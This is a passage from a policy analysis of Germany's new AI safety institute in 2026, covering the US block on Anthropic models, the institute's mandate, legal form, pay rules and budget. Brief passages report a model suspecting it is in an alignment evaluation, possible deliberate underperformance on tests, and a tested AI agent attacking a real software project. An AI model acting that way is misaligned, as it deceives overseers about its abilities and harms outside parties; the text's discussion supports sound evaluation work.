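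Bitkom said on 15 June that the block showed how dependent Germany and Europe were on the United States for powerful AI models, according to *US-Sperre für KI-Software löst Sorgen in Digitalbranche aus* (2026). Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt responded the next day, describing an international AI race in which countries that do not help shape the technology could very quickly find themselves "among the victims", according to DPA's *Minister: Germany needs to get serious on AI or face security risks* (2026). He expected that China might soon have comparable models and said Europe would do better to develop such abilities itself than to rely on "partners and friends".

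Dobrindt was talking about building models, a much larger undertaking than the testing planned for DE-AISI. The European Commission had been negotiating with Anthropic for weeks and said its talks would continue despite the block. A spokesman added that others increasingly saw the technology as "a strategic asset".

The block ended in stages. On 26 June the US government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, and that talks about Fable 5 would continue over the weekend. On 30 June, after 18 days, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when they could have it.

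Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, to tell the US government about malicious activity and to work with it on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back. Some European politicians spoke of an American "kill switch". OpenAI was affected too, having limited its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

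On 10 September, about three months after Anthropic's offer, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that a newer version, 5.1, already existed and that ENISA did not have it. OpenAI had been quicker, at least with this agency. According to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, ENISA already had OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also gained access to its latest model, GPT-6-Astra. The Commission's announcement did not extend to the BSI, which had been talking to Anthropic since April.

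### Newer models and tests they may recognise

Newer models have replaced Mythos Preview as the main concern. When Anthropic brought back Mythos 5 at the end of June, it described the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 have followed. UK AISI wrote in April that its simulated networks without defenders would soon be too easy to tell the strongest models apart, and planned new ones with active monitoring and a simulated response to attacks. DE-AISI would therefore have to keep developing its own tests rather than just copy the British ones from spring 2026.

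A newer difficulty is that models may notice when they are being tested. In December 2026 UK AISI reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which makes good results harder to trust, although suspicion alone does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

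Tests of ability are less affected, and mainly when a model fails. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it identified the situation as a test, but if it fails, testers now have to consider whether it deliberately underperformed.

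## June 2026: the decision to found the institute and the dispute over its mandate

The National Security Council decided to found DE-AISI on Monday, 8 June 2026, four days before the American government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. The public knows the decision mainly from a short statement by government spokesman Stefan Kornelius that evening. According to Table.Media's *National Security Council will meet in secret like its predecessor body* (2025), Kornelius had announced in October 2025 that the Council would deliberate and decide in secret. The full decision may therefore describe the institute's tasks more precisely than the statement.

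### What the government announced

Unternehmen-Heute's *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen*, a dts news agency report, lists two tasks for the institute from the statement: pooling the capacity for analysing modern AI models and exchanging more information with similar institutes abroad. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* adds a third, developing shared standards with international partners. The government left open the institute's legal form, budget and permanent location.

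It is harder to tell how far the Council wanted the institute to concentrate on cybersecurity. The dts report says in a sentence about the meeting that the Council assessed what advanced AI models mean for cybersecurity in Germany, but its separate sentence about the institute does not limit the institute to that subject. The Decoder combined the two and described the institute's goal in terms of the effect on German cybersecurity. Pralle and colleagues write more cautiously that the decision "seems to refer mainly" to cybersecurity. That is a reasonable guess, because the Council took up the subject in response to Claude Mythos, but the published wording also allows a wider reading.

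At the same meeting the Council ordered a review of the laws that secure supplies for the population and the armed forces in a crisis. The subheading of Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) wrongly lists this review as one of the institute's tasks, but it was a separate decision. The defence and interior ministries drew up the outline of the reform. In *Eckpunkte zur Novellierung der Sicherstellungs- und Vorsorgegesetze*, from the defence ministry (BMVg), the government says the old rules no longer fully match today's threats and technology. It wants to reassess these laws and adapt them where necessary because of dependencies in critical areas such as energy, food, water, healthcare, information technology, finance and transport. The cabinet adopted the outline at the start of July (BMVg, 2026).

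On 9 June, Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said the institute should test new models quickly and advise the government, DPA reported. Pralle and colleagues quote his wish for "top expertise from world-class experts". This plan goes well beyond pooling capacity, which a government can do by bringing together people it already employs. In Germany, those people had not been able to test Mythos. To test new models quickly, the institute would need access to them, computing power and specialists whom the state would first have to hire.

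Lausitzer Rundschau's *Neues KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026) reported that people in the field were pleased with the decision. Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, said that Germany was drawing level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France (Bitkom, 2026). Her comparison was generous to Germany, which had only decided to found an institute, while those countries had working ones.

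### Which risks the institute should study

Bitkom's position paper, also from June, contains the most detailed case for a narrow mandate. Bitkom wants the institute to study four risks (offensive cyber capability, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation) and to focus on how they affect Germany's national security and sovereignty. It wants the institute to stay out of labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics.

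Researchers at DFKI want a wider remit, according to Wählisch. They would add human oversight, ethics and privacy to the institute's subjects, along with the AI that people encounter at work, in medical care and in dealings with the police or other public services.

Bitkom's first reason for the narrow list is that other bodies already handle the rest. The BNetzA, for example, supervises certain AI systems that employers use to manage workers, and data protection authorities handle the misuse of personal data. If DE-AISI also covered these subjects, a company could receive two official opinions on the same product.

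Bitkom's second reason is what it calls mission discipline. It thinks an institute that keeps to a few core tasks can better resist political capture and protect its technical reputation. Suppose an interior minister wanted support for a disputed police facial recognition system. An institute with policing in its remit would find it hard to refuse to write a report, and one side would call the report partisan whatever it said. The institute might later need both sides to believe its warning about a cyberattack.

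Bitkom also has a commercial interest in a narrow mandate, because its members sell AI systems to employers, hospitals and public authorities and would prefer that fewer bodies examine those systems. But the existing supervisors would remain in place under a narrow mandate, so Bitkom's members would still face some scrutiny.

There is also a good argument for the wider remit. Most people are far more likely to encounter AI in a job application or a public office than in a plot to build a biological weapon. Harm from these everyday uses can be serious for the person affected, and it can add up when many authorities use the same faulty model. With a narrower remit, an institute meant to advise the government on AI risks would have little to offer on the AI that the government itself uses.

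Kevin Baum's complaint about fragmentation, which lay behind the DAISI proposal of October 2025, is also a reply to Bitkom. Bitkom is right that other bodies are responsible for privacy, but a data protection authority may know the law well and still have nobody who can find out which personal data a large model has memorised. A joint institute could do that technical work for all the responsible authorities.

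Bitkom would probably answer that other authorities can ask the institute for help. It notes that other British ministries now regularly ask UK AISI for advice. On subjects such as AI competitiveness and building data centres, it wants other parts of the German government to take the lead and draw on DE-AISI's expertise. The same arrangement could work for privacy or employment, but an overworked institute would put such requests last, and the authority that asked would have no right to complain.

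The two lists overlap more than their supporters suggest. The researchers list human oversight and Bitkom lists loss of control, but people lose control of an AI system when their oversight of it fails badly enough. Mass manipulation is similarly hard to classify. Bitkom would count a chatbot that pushes millions of people towards a political party as a matter of national security, while pushing them towards an expensive insurance policy is a matter of consumer protection. Yet testers might use much the same experiment in both cases to measure how persuasive the model is.

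For the first few years, the narrow list seems the better choice. Germany already has authorities with legal powers over most of the wider subjects, but it has little state capacity to test whether frontier models could help with biological weapons or lead to loss of control. The wider subjects also require different work. An examiner checking whether a recruitment program treats women unfairly needs the employer's data and some knowledge of labour law, not the ability to attack a simulated network. The strongest objection is that the list may never be expanded later, which would leave the researchers' subjects with no place in the institute.

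Even Bitkom's narrow list covers much more than cybersecurity. The government has since moved toward a broader mandate. Pralle and colleagues report that Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary, spoke of building up an institution with a broader remit, and that the BMDS has announced that the institute will cover more subjects in a second phase. Neither has fully specified how far the expansion would go.

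The government's wording was also broader than Bitkom's in covering the opportunities of advanced AI as well as the risks. In DPA's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026), the government says the institute should help it assess both. The announcement of 31 August kept the opportunities and added German resilience in AI. Dehmel welcomed the inclusion of opportunities on behalf of Bitkom, but it fits badly with the association's call for discipline, because a study of what a new model could do for German industry is quite close to the work on competitiveness that Bitkom wants to leave to others.

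### Which models it should test

Pralle and colleagues argue that copying the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk would leave dangerous gaps. It would be the simplest solution, because the law already defines the category and requires providers to report such models, so the institute could start from an existing list.

Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, some of which they fear could make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen. These models learn from DNA sequences in much the same way as a chatbot learns from text. They learn which sequences tend to occur together and can then suggest new ones, which is useful for biologists.

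A genome model cannot draft a contract or write an email, so it would probably not count as a general-purpose model, the only kind the Act's category covers. Training it with more computing power would not change this. The institute could therefore miss a model that contributes to one of Bitkom's four risks because the model can do little else. Bitkom's paper has a similar gap because it refers throughout to "frontier AI models", a term people usually apply to the most capable general models.

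The Seoul Statement of Intent would be an even worse guide, because it describes the work of AI safety institutes as concerning "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Read literally, that wording excludes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public.

Pralle and colleagues would rather include specialised models if they can create comparable risks. They also want a technology-neutral definition, so that the institute can test both openly available and proprietary models and its mandate is not tied to today's designs. The dispute over Fable 5 in June showed why open models matter. According to Anthropic, the openly available Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that had alarmed the American government. An attacker may prefer an open model, even if it is slightly weaker, because nobody can switch it off.

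A definition based on comparable risk has no clear limit. It could cover models that design proteins or plan chemical syntheses, and perhaps software that steers drones. Each kind would need its own specialists and tests. UK AISI's simulated company networks, for example, would be no use for testing a genome model, which would require people who understand viruses. A small institute that tried to cover everything would end up doing superficial checks, and a superficial check can be worse than none if a minister takes it as proof that a model is safe.

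Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that a wide reading of "frontier" could overstretch the institute, but they do not say where the limit should be. It would help to separate watching from testing. The institute could follow a wide range of models through published research and its partners abroad, and run its own tests only on the few with the most worrying abilities. The mandate would then need a broad clause on what to watch, and the institute's leadership could choose each year what to test.

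### What it should produce

There is less disagreement about what the institute should produce. Pralle and colleagues find that German proposals largely agree on situation reports, technical evaluations, supporting research, work on standards and cooperation with partner institutions. They differ more in how much weight they give each.

The situation reports would be for ministers and officials who have to act without being experts. Bitkom wants them to cover the state of frontier AI and its effects on national security, sovereignty and critical infrastructure, in a form that several ministries can use. After a model like Mythos, a useful report would identify the most exposed German systems and estimate how soon other models would catch up. The British results could not show which German systems were most exposed, because UK AISI had tested the model on networks it had built itself.

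Yearly or even quarterly reports would be too infrequent for some subjects. The British scores for Mythos, for example, were out of date after about five weeks. Pralle and colleagues therefore expect the institute to write urgent analyses between its regular reports when a risk changes suddenly.

The evidence for these reports comes from evaluations. Bitkom mentions capability tests, red-teaming, and analyses of possible misuse and of "emergent" abilities that matter for security, meaning abilities that nobody deliberately trained the model to have. Emergent abilities are difficult for a new institute to assess because a fixed list of tests is not enough. Its staff need time to explore a model, and developers often give outside testers little time.

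Research on safeguards takes longer, and the proposals differ on its scope. Bitkom wants the institute to investigate, evaluate and develop ways of making advanced models safer and easier to control. Pralle and colleagues describe the research more narrowly, as work "in service of" the institute's reports and evaluations. This difference could determine how many staff work on research that will not be useful to ministers this year.

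Bitkom also wants the institute's research to be clearly separate from that of existing research centres. This will be hard for safeguards, which researchers at DFKI and CISPA also study. Work on safeguards could earn DE-AISI the scientific reputation that Bitkom considers essential, but the institute would then compete with the two centres and might try to hire the same people. Its advantage would have to be access to unreleased models, which university groups seldom get.

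Standards come closest to regulation of all the outputs, although they look the most harmless. Bitkom wants the institute to contribute to international standards, including ISO standards, and to shared safety benchmarks. Under the AI Act, a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Experts who help write such a standard therefore influence what companies have to do, even if they have no power to enforce it. Fox and Leicht's proposal to leave the decisions to the existing standards bodies seems a sensible limit.

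Under the August announcement, the institute is also to pass security-relevant findings to business and civil society in a structured way, according to Pralle and colleagues. Bitkom's paper had concentrated on reports to the government, although Bitkom's own members would be among those to benefit from this wider sharing. A hospital or a waterworks can do more with a timely warning than a ministry can, but a warning detailed enough to help a hospital may also help an attacker.

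### European cyber AI and the question of duplication

The KI Bundesverband, an association of AI companies in Germany, wanted the state to do more than test and report. Its *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register dated 29 June, calls for a national institute to prepare Germany for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It also calls for Germany and Europe to build their own "cyber AI stacks", meaning all the technology needed to detect, analyse and stop attacks, from the AI model to the tools that a security team uses.

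The lobbying letter *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (7 May 2026) takes up a similar theme, warning that AI is already an offensive cyber weapon. The American block in June strengthened the case for European technology. A hospital that relies on an American model to defend its network could lose that model overnight, as users of Fable 5 did.

However, building a defence system is a different job from testing a model. The state would need to train or adapt models, pay for the computing power and keep the system running in thousands of organisations. The association has an obvious interest in such a programme because its members would be natural suppliers. That interest does not make the demand unreasonable, but DE-AISI would be the wrong body to carry it out. If the institute built its own defensive AI, it would compete with the companies whose unreleased models it wants to see, and it would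 eventually have to judge its own products. Bitkom's paper rules out operational defence, and its narrow mandate is clearly better on this point. The institute could still test European defence tools and report how well they work.

Other critics asked why Germany needed the institute. According to Die Zeit's summary of the decision, the BSI had handled these tasks until then. PulseAugur's *Germany establishes independent AI Security Institute* cited a German post that made the same objection, beginning "new body, old structures". Two weeks after the decision, Zinn (2026) described the National Security Council as responsible for political coordination and the BSI as the technical hub of German cyber defence. If the BSI is already the hub, adding a second cybersecurity body could lead to two teams studying the same model and a ministry having to choose between their reports.

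The objection is partly right. The BSI had the responsibility and some of the expertise, but it could not test Mythos. This might be an argument for giving the BSI more money and staff instead of founding a new institute.

The case for expanding the BSI instead depends on the institute's mandate. If DE-AISI dealt only with cyberattacks, a larger BSI department could probably do the same work with less delay. If it covers all four of Bitkom's risks, it needs knowledge of biology, persuasion and the behaviour of AI agents, much of which lies outside the usual work of a cybersecurity agency. A separate institute is therefore harder to justify if it deals only with cybersecurity. Bitkom asks the government to connect DE-AISI with the national cybersecurity strategy and to avoid duplicating the BSI and the BNetzA, but the first phase will involve some duplication because the two agencies supply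 the institute's initial capacity.

### Does an unsettled mandate cost access?

In a report first published on 19 August 2026 and later updated, Pralle and colleagues argue that the uncertainty is itself harmful. If the institute's remit may later grow into what they call "adjacent, potentially regulatory territory", a developer must consider that today's research partner could cause it legal trouble in a few years. A cautious company might wait until the mandate is clear before cooperating, and by then its model would already be on the market.

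The argument is plausible, but Pralle and colleagues name no developer that has held back a model for this reason. It also combines uncertainty about what the institute studies with uncertainty about its powers. A company has good reason to fear a body that may one day impose fines, but less reason to care how many risks a body without powers studies. The BSI's assurance that DE-AISI will not regulate has reduced the uncertainty about powers, although only a law could make that assurance hard to reverse.

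The subjects the institute studies can still indirectly affect its access to models. If it studied privacy, a data protection authority that can impose fines might take an interest in its findings about a model. A developer might then refuse access even though the institute itself posed no threat. This partly supports Bitkom's narrow list, but the BSI's enforcement staff could take the same interest in cyber findings, so a narrow list does not remove the problem.

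Experience abroad gives the theory only limited support. The British and American institutes both changed their names and priorities in 2025, and both still helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026. The change of mandate evidently did not end their access. But both had moved towards national security, and neither had gained powers to fine developers, so their experience is weak evidence about a move in the other direction. UK AISI has also had difficulty getting some models before release, which suggests that a clear advisory role is not enough to secure access.

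ENISA's case fits the theory even less well. Anthropic agreed to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos even though the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models. The American block in June came before ENISA had received access, and no German mandate, however precise, could have prevented it. Politicians in Berlin also noticed this dependence on the United States. *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, a motion by the Bündnis 90/Die Grünen parliamentary group for more European digital sovereignty, refers to the American intervention.

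OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), a lobby register entry of 5 August, supports a German institute and offers the company's experience from abroad. Such support requires little of OpenAI and gives it a chance to influence the institute's design. It is not a promise to share a model, but it suggests that at least one large developer did not see the unsettled mandate as a reason to stay away.

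Bitkom says developers give UK AISI access because they benefit from its competence. Competence may therefore matter more than the wording of a mandate, but an unclear mandate could still make it harder for the German institute to hire the people who could persuade developers to cooperate. A leading researcher considering a move to Berlin will want to know whether the job is to study loss of control or to review software for public offices.

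## July 2026: legal form, pay and money

In July 2026, about a month after the founding decision, the federal government told parliament that it could not yet give details of DE-AISI's long-term legal structure. Pralle and colleagues, who report this answer, think the institute's legal form matters as much as the size of its budget, because it affects whether the institute can spend that budget well.

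The government could put off deciding on a legal form while the institute relied on BSI and BNetzA staff. But the institute will need its own legal form, or at least special rules, once it tries to hire researchers who could work for Anthropic or OpenAI instead.

### The pay problem

Digital Minister Wildberger wants people of that kind, but German federal agencies normally pay staff on fixed scales. The requirements of the post determine the pay grade, and pay within the grade rises with experience. This protects against favouritism and waste, but when a candidate has a much better offer, a head of department can do little to respond within a few days.

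The pay gap between the state and the AI companies has probably widened. Pralle and colleagues cite the payroll platform Rise, which recorded a 45 per cent increase in pay for AI safety and alignment specialists since 2023. This figure comes from one company and measures pay growth rather than pay levels, so it cannot show how far a German salary would fall short.

Moving the institute out of the civil service would not by itself solve the pay problem, because the pay-parity rule (*Besserstellungsverbot*) bars federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Without this rule, a ministry could get around its own pay scales by founding a company, giving it a grant and letting it set its own salaries. The rule is sensible in general but fits an AI safety institute badly. Few federal employees do comparable work, and a comparison based on degree and years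 of experience would leave out the skill that justifies the candidate's higher salary.

Britain has dealt with this by paying UK AISI's staff more than other civil servants, though neither Pralle and colleagues nor Bitkom gives actual salaries. Pralle and colleagues put the institute's annual funding at 66 million pounds, or over 76 million euros. It had about 250 employees in June 2026, which makes roughly 260,000 pounds per employee. That funding has to cover much more than pay, so the figure is a poor guide to what a researcher there earns.

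Money was also only part of the reason for the British institute's success. Bitkom writes that the British institute recruited a team of leading researchers and experts from AI companies in its first eleven weeks, and that the then prime minister personally helped recruit the first of them. It expects a German institute to attract people mainly through its mission, its speed and the quality of its technical work. The German institute would still have to pay above the public pay scale, because a researcher who would take an interesting job for half of a company's offer may not take it for a quarter.

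Bitkom therefore wants Germany to begin by hiring a technical director with an outstanding international reputation, who would then choose the founding team. This order seems right, because good researchers want to know who they will be working with, and an official who has never tested a frontier model will find it hard to judge whether a candidate is excellent or only confident. But the institute's first contract may then be its most expensive, and it will need to solve the pay problem before it has any other staff.

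### How a federally owned GmbH would work

The most popular solution is a federally owned limited liability company (GmbH), which a Kira Center paper suggested in 2025. Bitkom favours it, as do Pralle and colleagues. German lawyers call such a step formal privatisation. The state keeps the task and the ownership and changes only the kind of organisation that does the work, so no private investor would have a share in DE-AISI.

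Germany already has a model in SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, a GmbH owned entirely by the federal government that funds high-risk innovation projects. Since 2023 it has had its own statute, the SPRIND Act (*SPRIND-Freiheitsgesetz*, or "freedom act"). Its work is quite different from testing AI models, but it also has to decide quickly and compete with private companies for staff.

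Bitkom thinks a cabinet decision would be enough to found the company. The government would then write the articles of association, the company's basic rules, and could adapt them to the institute's work, for example by stating that the company does research and gives advice but does not supervise anyone. As sole shareholder, the government would also appoint the managing director.

The director could then hire staff under private law. Public-sector collective agreements would not bind the company in the way they bind a federal authority, so unusual contracts would be easier to write. But the pay-parity rule would still apply, because the company would depend on federal funding.

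Section 5 of SPRIND's statute provides a way around this by letting the company itself decide to pay someone more than a comparable federal employee when compelling reasons require it. Parliament reasoned that negotiations in highly competitive fields have to move quickly and end in a binding agreement. Suppose DE-AISI wants to hire a specialist in AI-assisted cyberattacks who must answer another employer within a week. With a rule like section 5, the director could make a firm offer at the interview. If the director first had to ask a ministry for an exception, the candidate might well accept the other job before the ministry replied.

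The exemption would not allow high pay for everyone. The director would have a good case for paying a leading researcher more, but a weak one for an accountant, whom the institute could hire at normal federal pay. The difference in pay might cause resentment, especially if the researcher worked next to a BSI colleague who did similar tests for much less. Higher pay could also tempt the BSI's best people to move to the institute, which would leave the government with little more expertise than before.

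The company form could also make the budget more flexible. Federal bodies normally receive money for one year and generally lose whatever they have not spent by the end of it. The Federal Budget Code allows an exception called self-administration (*Selbstbewirtschaftung*), which lets a body keep money past the end of the year and move it between approved purposes. Section 3(2) of the SPRIND Act applies this exception to 30 per cent of the company's annual federal funding.

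If DE-AISI received 75 million euros a year on SPRIND's terms, it could carry over up to 22.5 million. For example, it might set aside 15 million for computing power and outside specialists to test a model due in November, and the developer might then postpone the release until February. The institute could keep the full 15 million for the test, whereas under the ordinary rules it would have to give up the money or spend it in December on something less useful.

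The 30 per cent limit could penalise the institute for hiring carefully in its early years. If it received 50 million euros in its first year but found only enough good people to spend 30 million, it could carry over 15 million and would lose the other 5 million. It would lose less if it filled its posts with whoever was available. Parliament could avoid this by setting a higher percentage for the build-up period.

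As the only shareholder, the government would have the right under company law to instruct the managing director and to obtain extensive information. If a new model alarmed the ministries, they could tell the institute to drop other work and examine the model. Pralle and colleagues see these rights as a way to keep the institute democratically accountable, although the government could also use them to pressure the institute over its findings.

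They also mention limited liability, which in principle caps the risk to the federal budget. If an AI agent under test in Germany attacked a real software project, as one did at UK AISI in July 2026, and the victims sued, an institute set up as a GmbH would normally be liable only with its own assets. But a government would be unlikely to let its own institute go bankrupt over such a case, so this is one of the weaker arguments for a GmbH.

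### What the company form does not provide

Most of these advantages come from the SPRIND Act rather than the company form. A GmbH founded by cabinet decision alone would have a director and articles of association, but it would still be subject to the pay-parity rule and would have no right to carry over 30 per cent of its funding. Pralle and colleagues stress that everything depends on the accompanying legislation, including the exemptions from the pay rule and the share of funding the company may carry over.

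Bitkom accepts this and proposes founding the company quickly, with a law to follow. The law would create the exemption from the pay-parity rule and, in the medium term, give the institute access to classified information. The plan's weakness is that Bitkom wants to recruit the technical director and founding team first, so they would negotiate before the law allowing competitive pay was in force. Unless the government granted individual exceptions in the meantime, it would have to ask the most sought-after candidates to trust that parliament would pass the law.

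Pralle and colleagues consider it an open question whether a public authority could get the same freedoms. It may be able to get many of them. Parliament made the exceptions for SPRIND and could write similar ones for a public body. Lawmakers have also extended self-administration to research institutions outside the universities to make them more competitive internationally. UK AISI pays competitively from inside a government department, so a separate company is not the only way to solve the problem, although British civil service law differs from German law.

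A new authority would also have disadvantages. The German constitution requires a federal statute to create an independent federal authority, so the government could not found one by cabinet decision alone. Public-sector pay rules would also apply from the start, and each exception would need its own justification. For a GmbH, the ministries could copy much of the SPRIND Act. This is probably the best argument for a GmbH, since the new institute is already two years behind its competitors abroad.

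The GmbH still looks like the better choice, but only together with a law. Without the law, the government would have to found a company and would gain little for recruitment. In that case, a department within the BSI with generous special allowances might do almost as well.

### How much money the institute would need

The proposals for the institute's budget are close together. Pralle and colleagues report a range from 60 million to at least 75 million euros a year. The upper figure comes from Bitkom, which wants at least 100 million euros for the first two years together and at least 75 million a year after that. Over four years, Bitkom's plan would cost at least 250 million euros, compared with 240 million at 60 million a year. The proposals differ mainly in that Bitkom wants to start more slowly and end at the British level.

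The British level of funding might not buy as much work in Germany. UK AISI has priority access to the British government's computing resources, which Bitkom mentions separately from the budget. If a German institute had to rent all its computing power, it would have less left for salaries. Bitkom wants the money to cover both competitive pay and secure technical infrastructure, but does not say how much should go to each.

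Bitkom wants the money released in stages, and only as the institute hires people with the right technical and scientific reputation. This would protect taxpayers from paying for a large institute with mediocre staff. But somebody would have to judge whether new employees were good enough, and if the ministry did so, it could withhold funds because it disliked the institute's reports. An outside panel of researchers could make the judgement without raising as much suspicion.

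Neither the 2026 nor the 2027 federal budget has a known allocation for the institute. Parliament passed the 2026 budget in November 2025, half a year before the National Security Council's decision. The cabinet adopted its 2027 draft in July 2026, after that decision, and could have included the institute. In August, Bitkom's *Der Bundeshaushalt 2027 aus Sicht der digitalen Wirtschaft* (2026) still described it as unclear whether the draft contained money for the institute, and under which heading. Parliament could still change the draft in the autumn.

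Several existing budget lines could pay for at least part of the work. The table shows the most obvious ones, in millions of euros. The 2026 figures are calculated from the changes that Bitkom lists.

| Budget line | 2026 | Draft for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BMDS: AI governance and basic digital services | 79.4 | 77.8 |
| BMDS: sovereign data infrastructure, data availability and AI | 89.0 | 81.2 |
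| BMDS: innovative applications of AI | 26.0 | 35.2 |
| BSI: specialist administrative spending | 95.3 | 153.7 |
| BSI: information technology equipment and software | 43.3 | 93.9 |

The digital ministry has little money to spare. Its three AI budget lines total 194.2 million euros in the draft, slightly less than in 2026. The institute Bitkom wants, at 75 million a year, would take almost two fifths of that, and the ministry would have to cut projects that already depend on the money. Only the line for AI applications grows, and its increase of 9.2 million would cover about an eighth of the institute's annual cost.

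The BSI is in a much better position, as its two budget lines grow by 109 million euros in total. Bitkom attributes the increase to the agency's growing list of tasks but notes that the budget plan does not detail how the BSI will distribute the extra money. Some of it may go to DE-AISI. If so, the security half of the nucleus could grow in 2027 while the safety half at the BNetzA waited for funds, and the institute would lean towards cybersecurity even though nobody had decided that it should.

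The debt brake, Germany's constitutional limit on government borrowing, could push in the same direction. Spending on IT security is now among the exceptions, so the finance ministry would find it easier to pay for tests of a model's hacking skills than for research on biological weapons or loss of control, which might not qualify. An institute with a broad mandate would probably need at least some money from the ordinary budget, where the government is trying to close a deficit.

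The government could still pay for DE-AISI without a separate budget line, using a special fund or the general budgets of the two agencies. Bitkom suspects that it may have moved other AI funding out of the economics ministry's budget. The ministry's funds for industrial data processing and AI fall by 162.1 million euros in the draft, but a similar item in a separate fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality rises from 10 million to 250 million.

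Hidden funding, though, helps recruitment little more than no funding would, because a researcher who gives up a permanent job wants to know that the new employer will still exist in three years. A clear task can help an institution secure money. The federal data protection commissioner's budget, for example, rises by 5.9 million euros to 58.1 million because of its new work under the AI Act and the EU's Data Act. DE-AISI has no statute that would give it a similar claim to funding.

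### Political independence

An institute that depends on the government for its money and its director also depends on it politically. In June 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and turned it towards national security and competitiveness. It could do this without a vote because Congress had never set out the institute's mission in law.

Wählisch uses this case to warn that a new government can change which risks an institute studies and how it deals with companies. The American case only partly supports this warning, because the US government continued to test models such as Claude Fable 5 after the change. An elected government may legitimately decide that cyberattacks are more urgent than other risks. Suppressing a result or having it rewritten would be far more serious, but the renaming alone is not evidence that this happened.

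Wählisch similarly distinguishes political decisions from scientific findings. He thinks deciding which risks are acceptable is a political task, so Germany neither can nor should keep politics entirely out of a publicly funded body. But he thinks scientific findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. To protect the institute, he proposes stable funding, transparent research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings.

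A GmbH would not provide this protection by itself. The federal government's right to instruct the managing director could extend to the institute's reports unless the rules excluded them, and the owner of a GmbH can normally dismiss its director at any time. The articles of association could forbid instructions about scientific results and allow dismissal only for serious reasons, but a government that owns the whole company can change them. A ban in a statute would be safer, because a minister would need a majority in parliament to remove it and would have to justify the removal in public.

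Such a statute could let a minister tell the institute what to study but not what to conclude. The minister could then order an urgent study of a new model, but could not tell the institute to call the model safe. The minister could still disagree with the finding and decide differently. This would give the government the part of the shareholder's right to instruct that it needs from an advisory body.

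Bitkom wants to attach DE-AISI to the BMDS and involve the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries. It argues that unless one ministry is clearly in charge, the institute will lose time while several ministries agree on each step. The argument about speed is convincing, but the BMDS also promotes AI and is about to spend more on AI applications. If DE-AISI found a serious fault in a model that the ministry wanted to introduce in public offices, the ministry would have an obvious reason to delay the report. Such a delay could be the start of what Wählisch fears, which is that an institute without safeguards could become an extension of industrial policy.

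Published research priorities would make interference easier to notice. If the institute announced in January that it would study loss of control and then dropped the subject after a change of minister, parliament and outside researchers could ask why. The institute would have to keep some tests confidential, since a developer may not want others to know that it has a new model, but it could publish their general subjects without naming companies or dates.

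The freedom to publish also needs exceptions, because some findings would help attackers and others would reveal a developer's trade secrets. But a ministry could use these exceptions as an excuse to withhold findings that are merely embarrassing. One remedy would be to let the institute publish after a fixed period unless the ministry objects in writing on grounds of security or confidentiality.

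Stable funding is the hardest of Wählisch's safeguards to secure. Bitkom asks for a long-term guarantee, but parliament votes on the budget every year, and a later majority can break that promise. A right to carry over money would soften a sudden cut. With the full 22.5 million euros in reserve, an institute that costs 75 million a year could run for a little over three and a half months. That would give the director time to make the case in parliament, but it would not save the institute if the government was determined to close it.

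## August to December 2026: the start in Berlin and the first months

In early August 2026, a spokesperson for the digital ministry (BMDS) reportedly confirmed that the nucleus of DE-AISI, which combines capacity from the BSI and the BNetzA, was already operational. According to Pralle and colleagues, the spokesperson described a modular, step-by-step build-up and said that exchanges with the French and British institutes and the European AI Office were under way. The government did not formally announce DE-AISI until 31 August, twelve weeks after the National Security Council's decision.

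According to Bitkom, UK AISI had recruited its first team in about the same time. The German ministries started with people the state already employed. Neither Pralle and colleagues nor Berlin's business portal, which summarised the announcement, mentions any new employees.

### What the ministries announced

The news agency dpa-AFX reported that the institute had started work without a photo call or much fuss. The business portal Invest in Berlin wrote that it had "officially opened its doors", though the institute is virtual.

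The government says the institute is meant to keep pace with AI development and to assess quickly and in technical depth what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. It calls the institute a "think and do tank" to distinguish it from a regulator. The "do" presumably refers to testing models and helping to write international standards.

Digital Minister Wildberger said Germany needed an institute that could move as fast as the technology. Interior Minister Dobrindt stressed that AI had to stay controllable even while Germany tried to keep up with its progress. His statement, shortened to "AI must remain controllable", is the new institute's motto, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026).

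Wildberger's aim is easier to check. The British scores for Claude Mythos Preview went out of date in about five weeks, so if DE-AISI spent half a year on each model, ministers would be reading about models that attackers had already replaced. Dobrindt's aim is mostly beyond the institute's control. If its testers found that an AI agent ignored a command to stop, they could warn the ministries, but only the developer could change the model.

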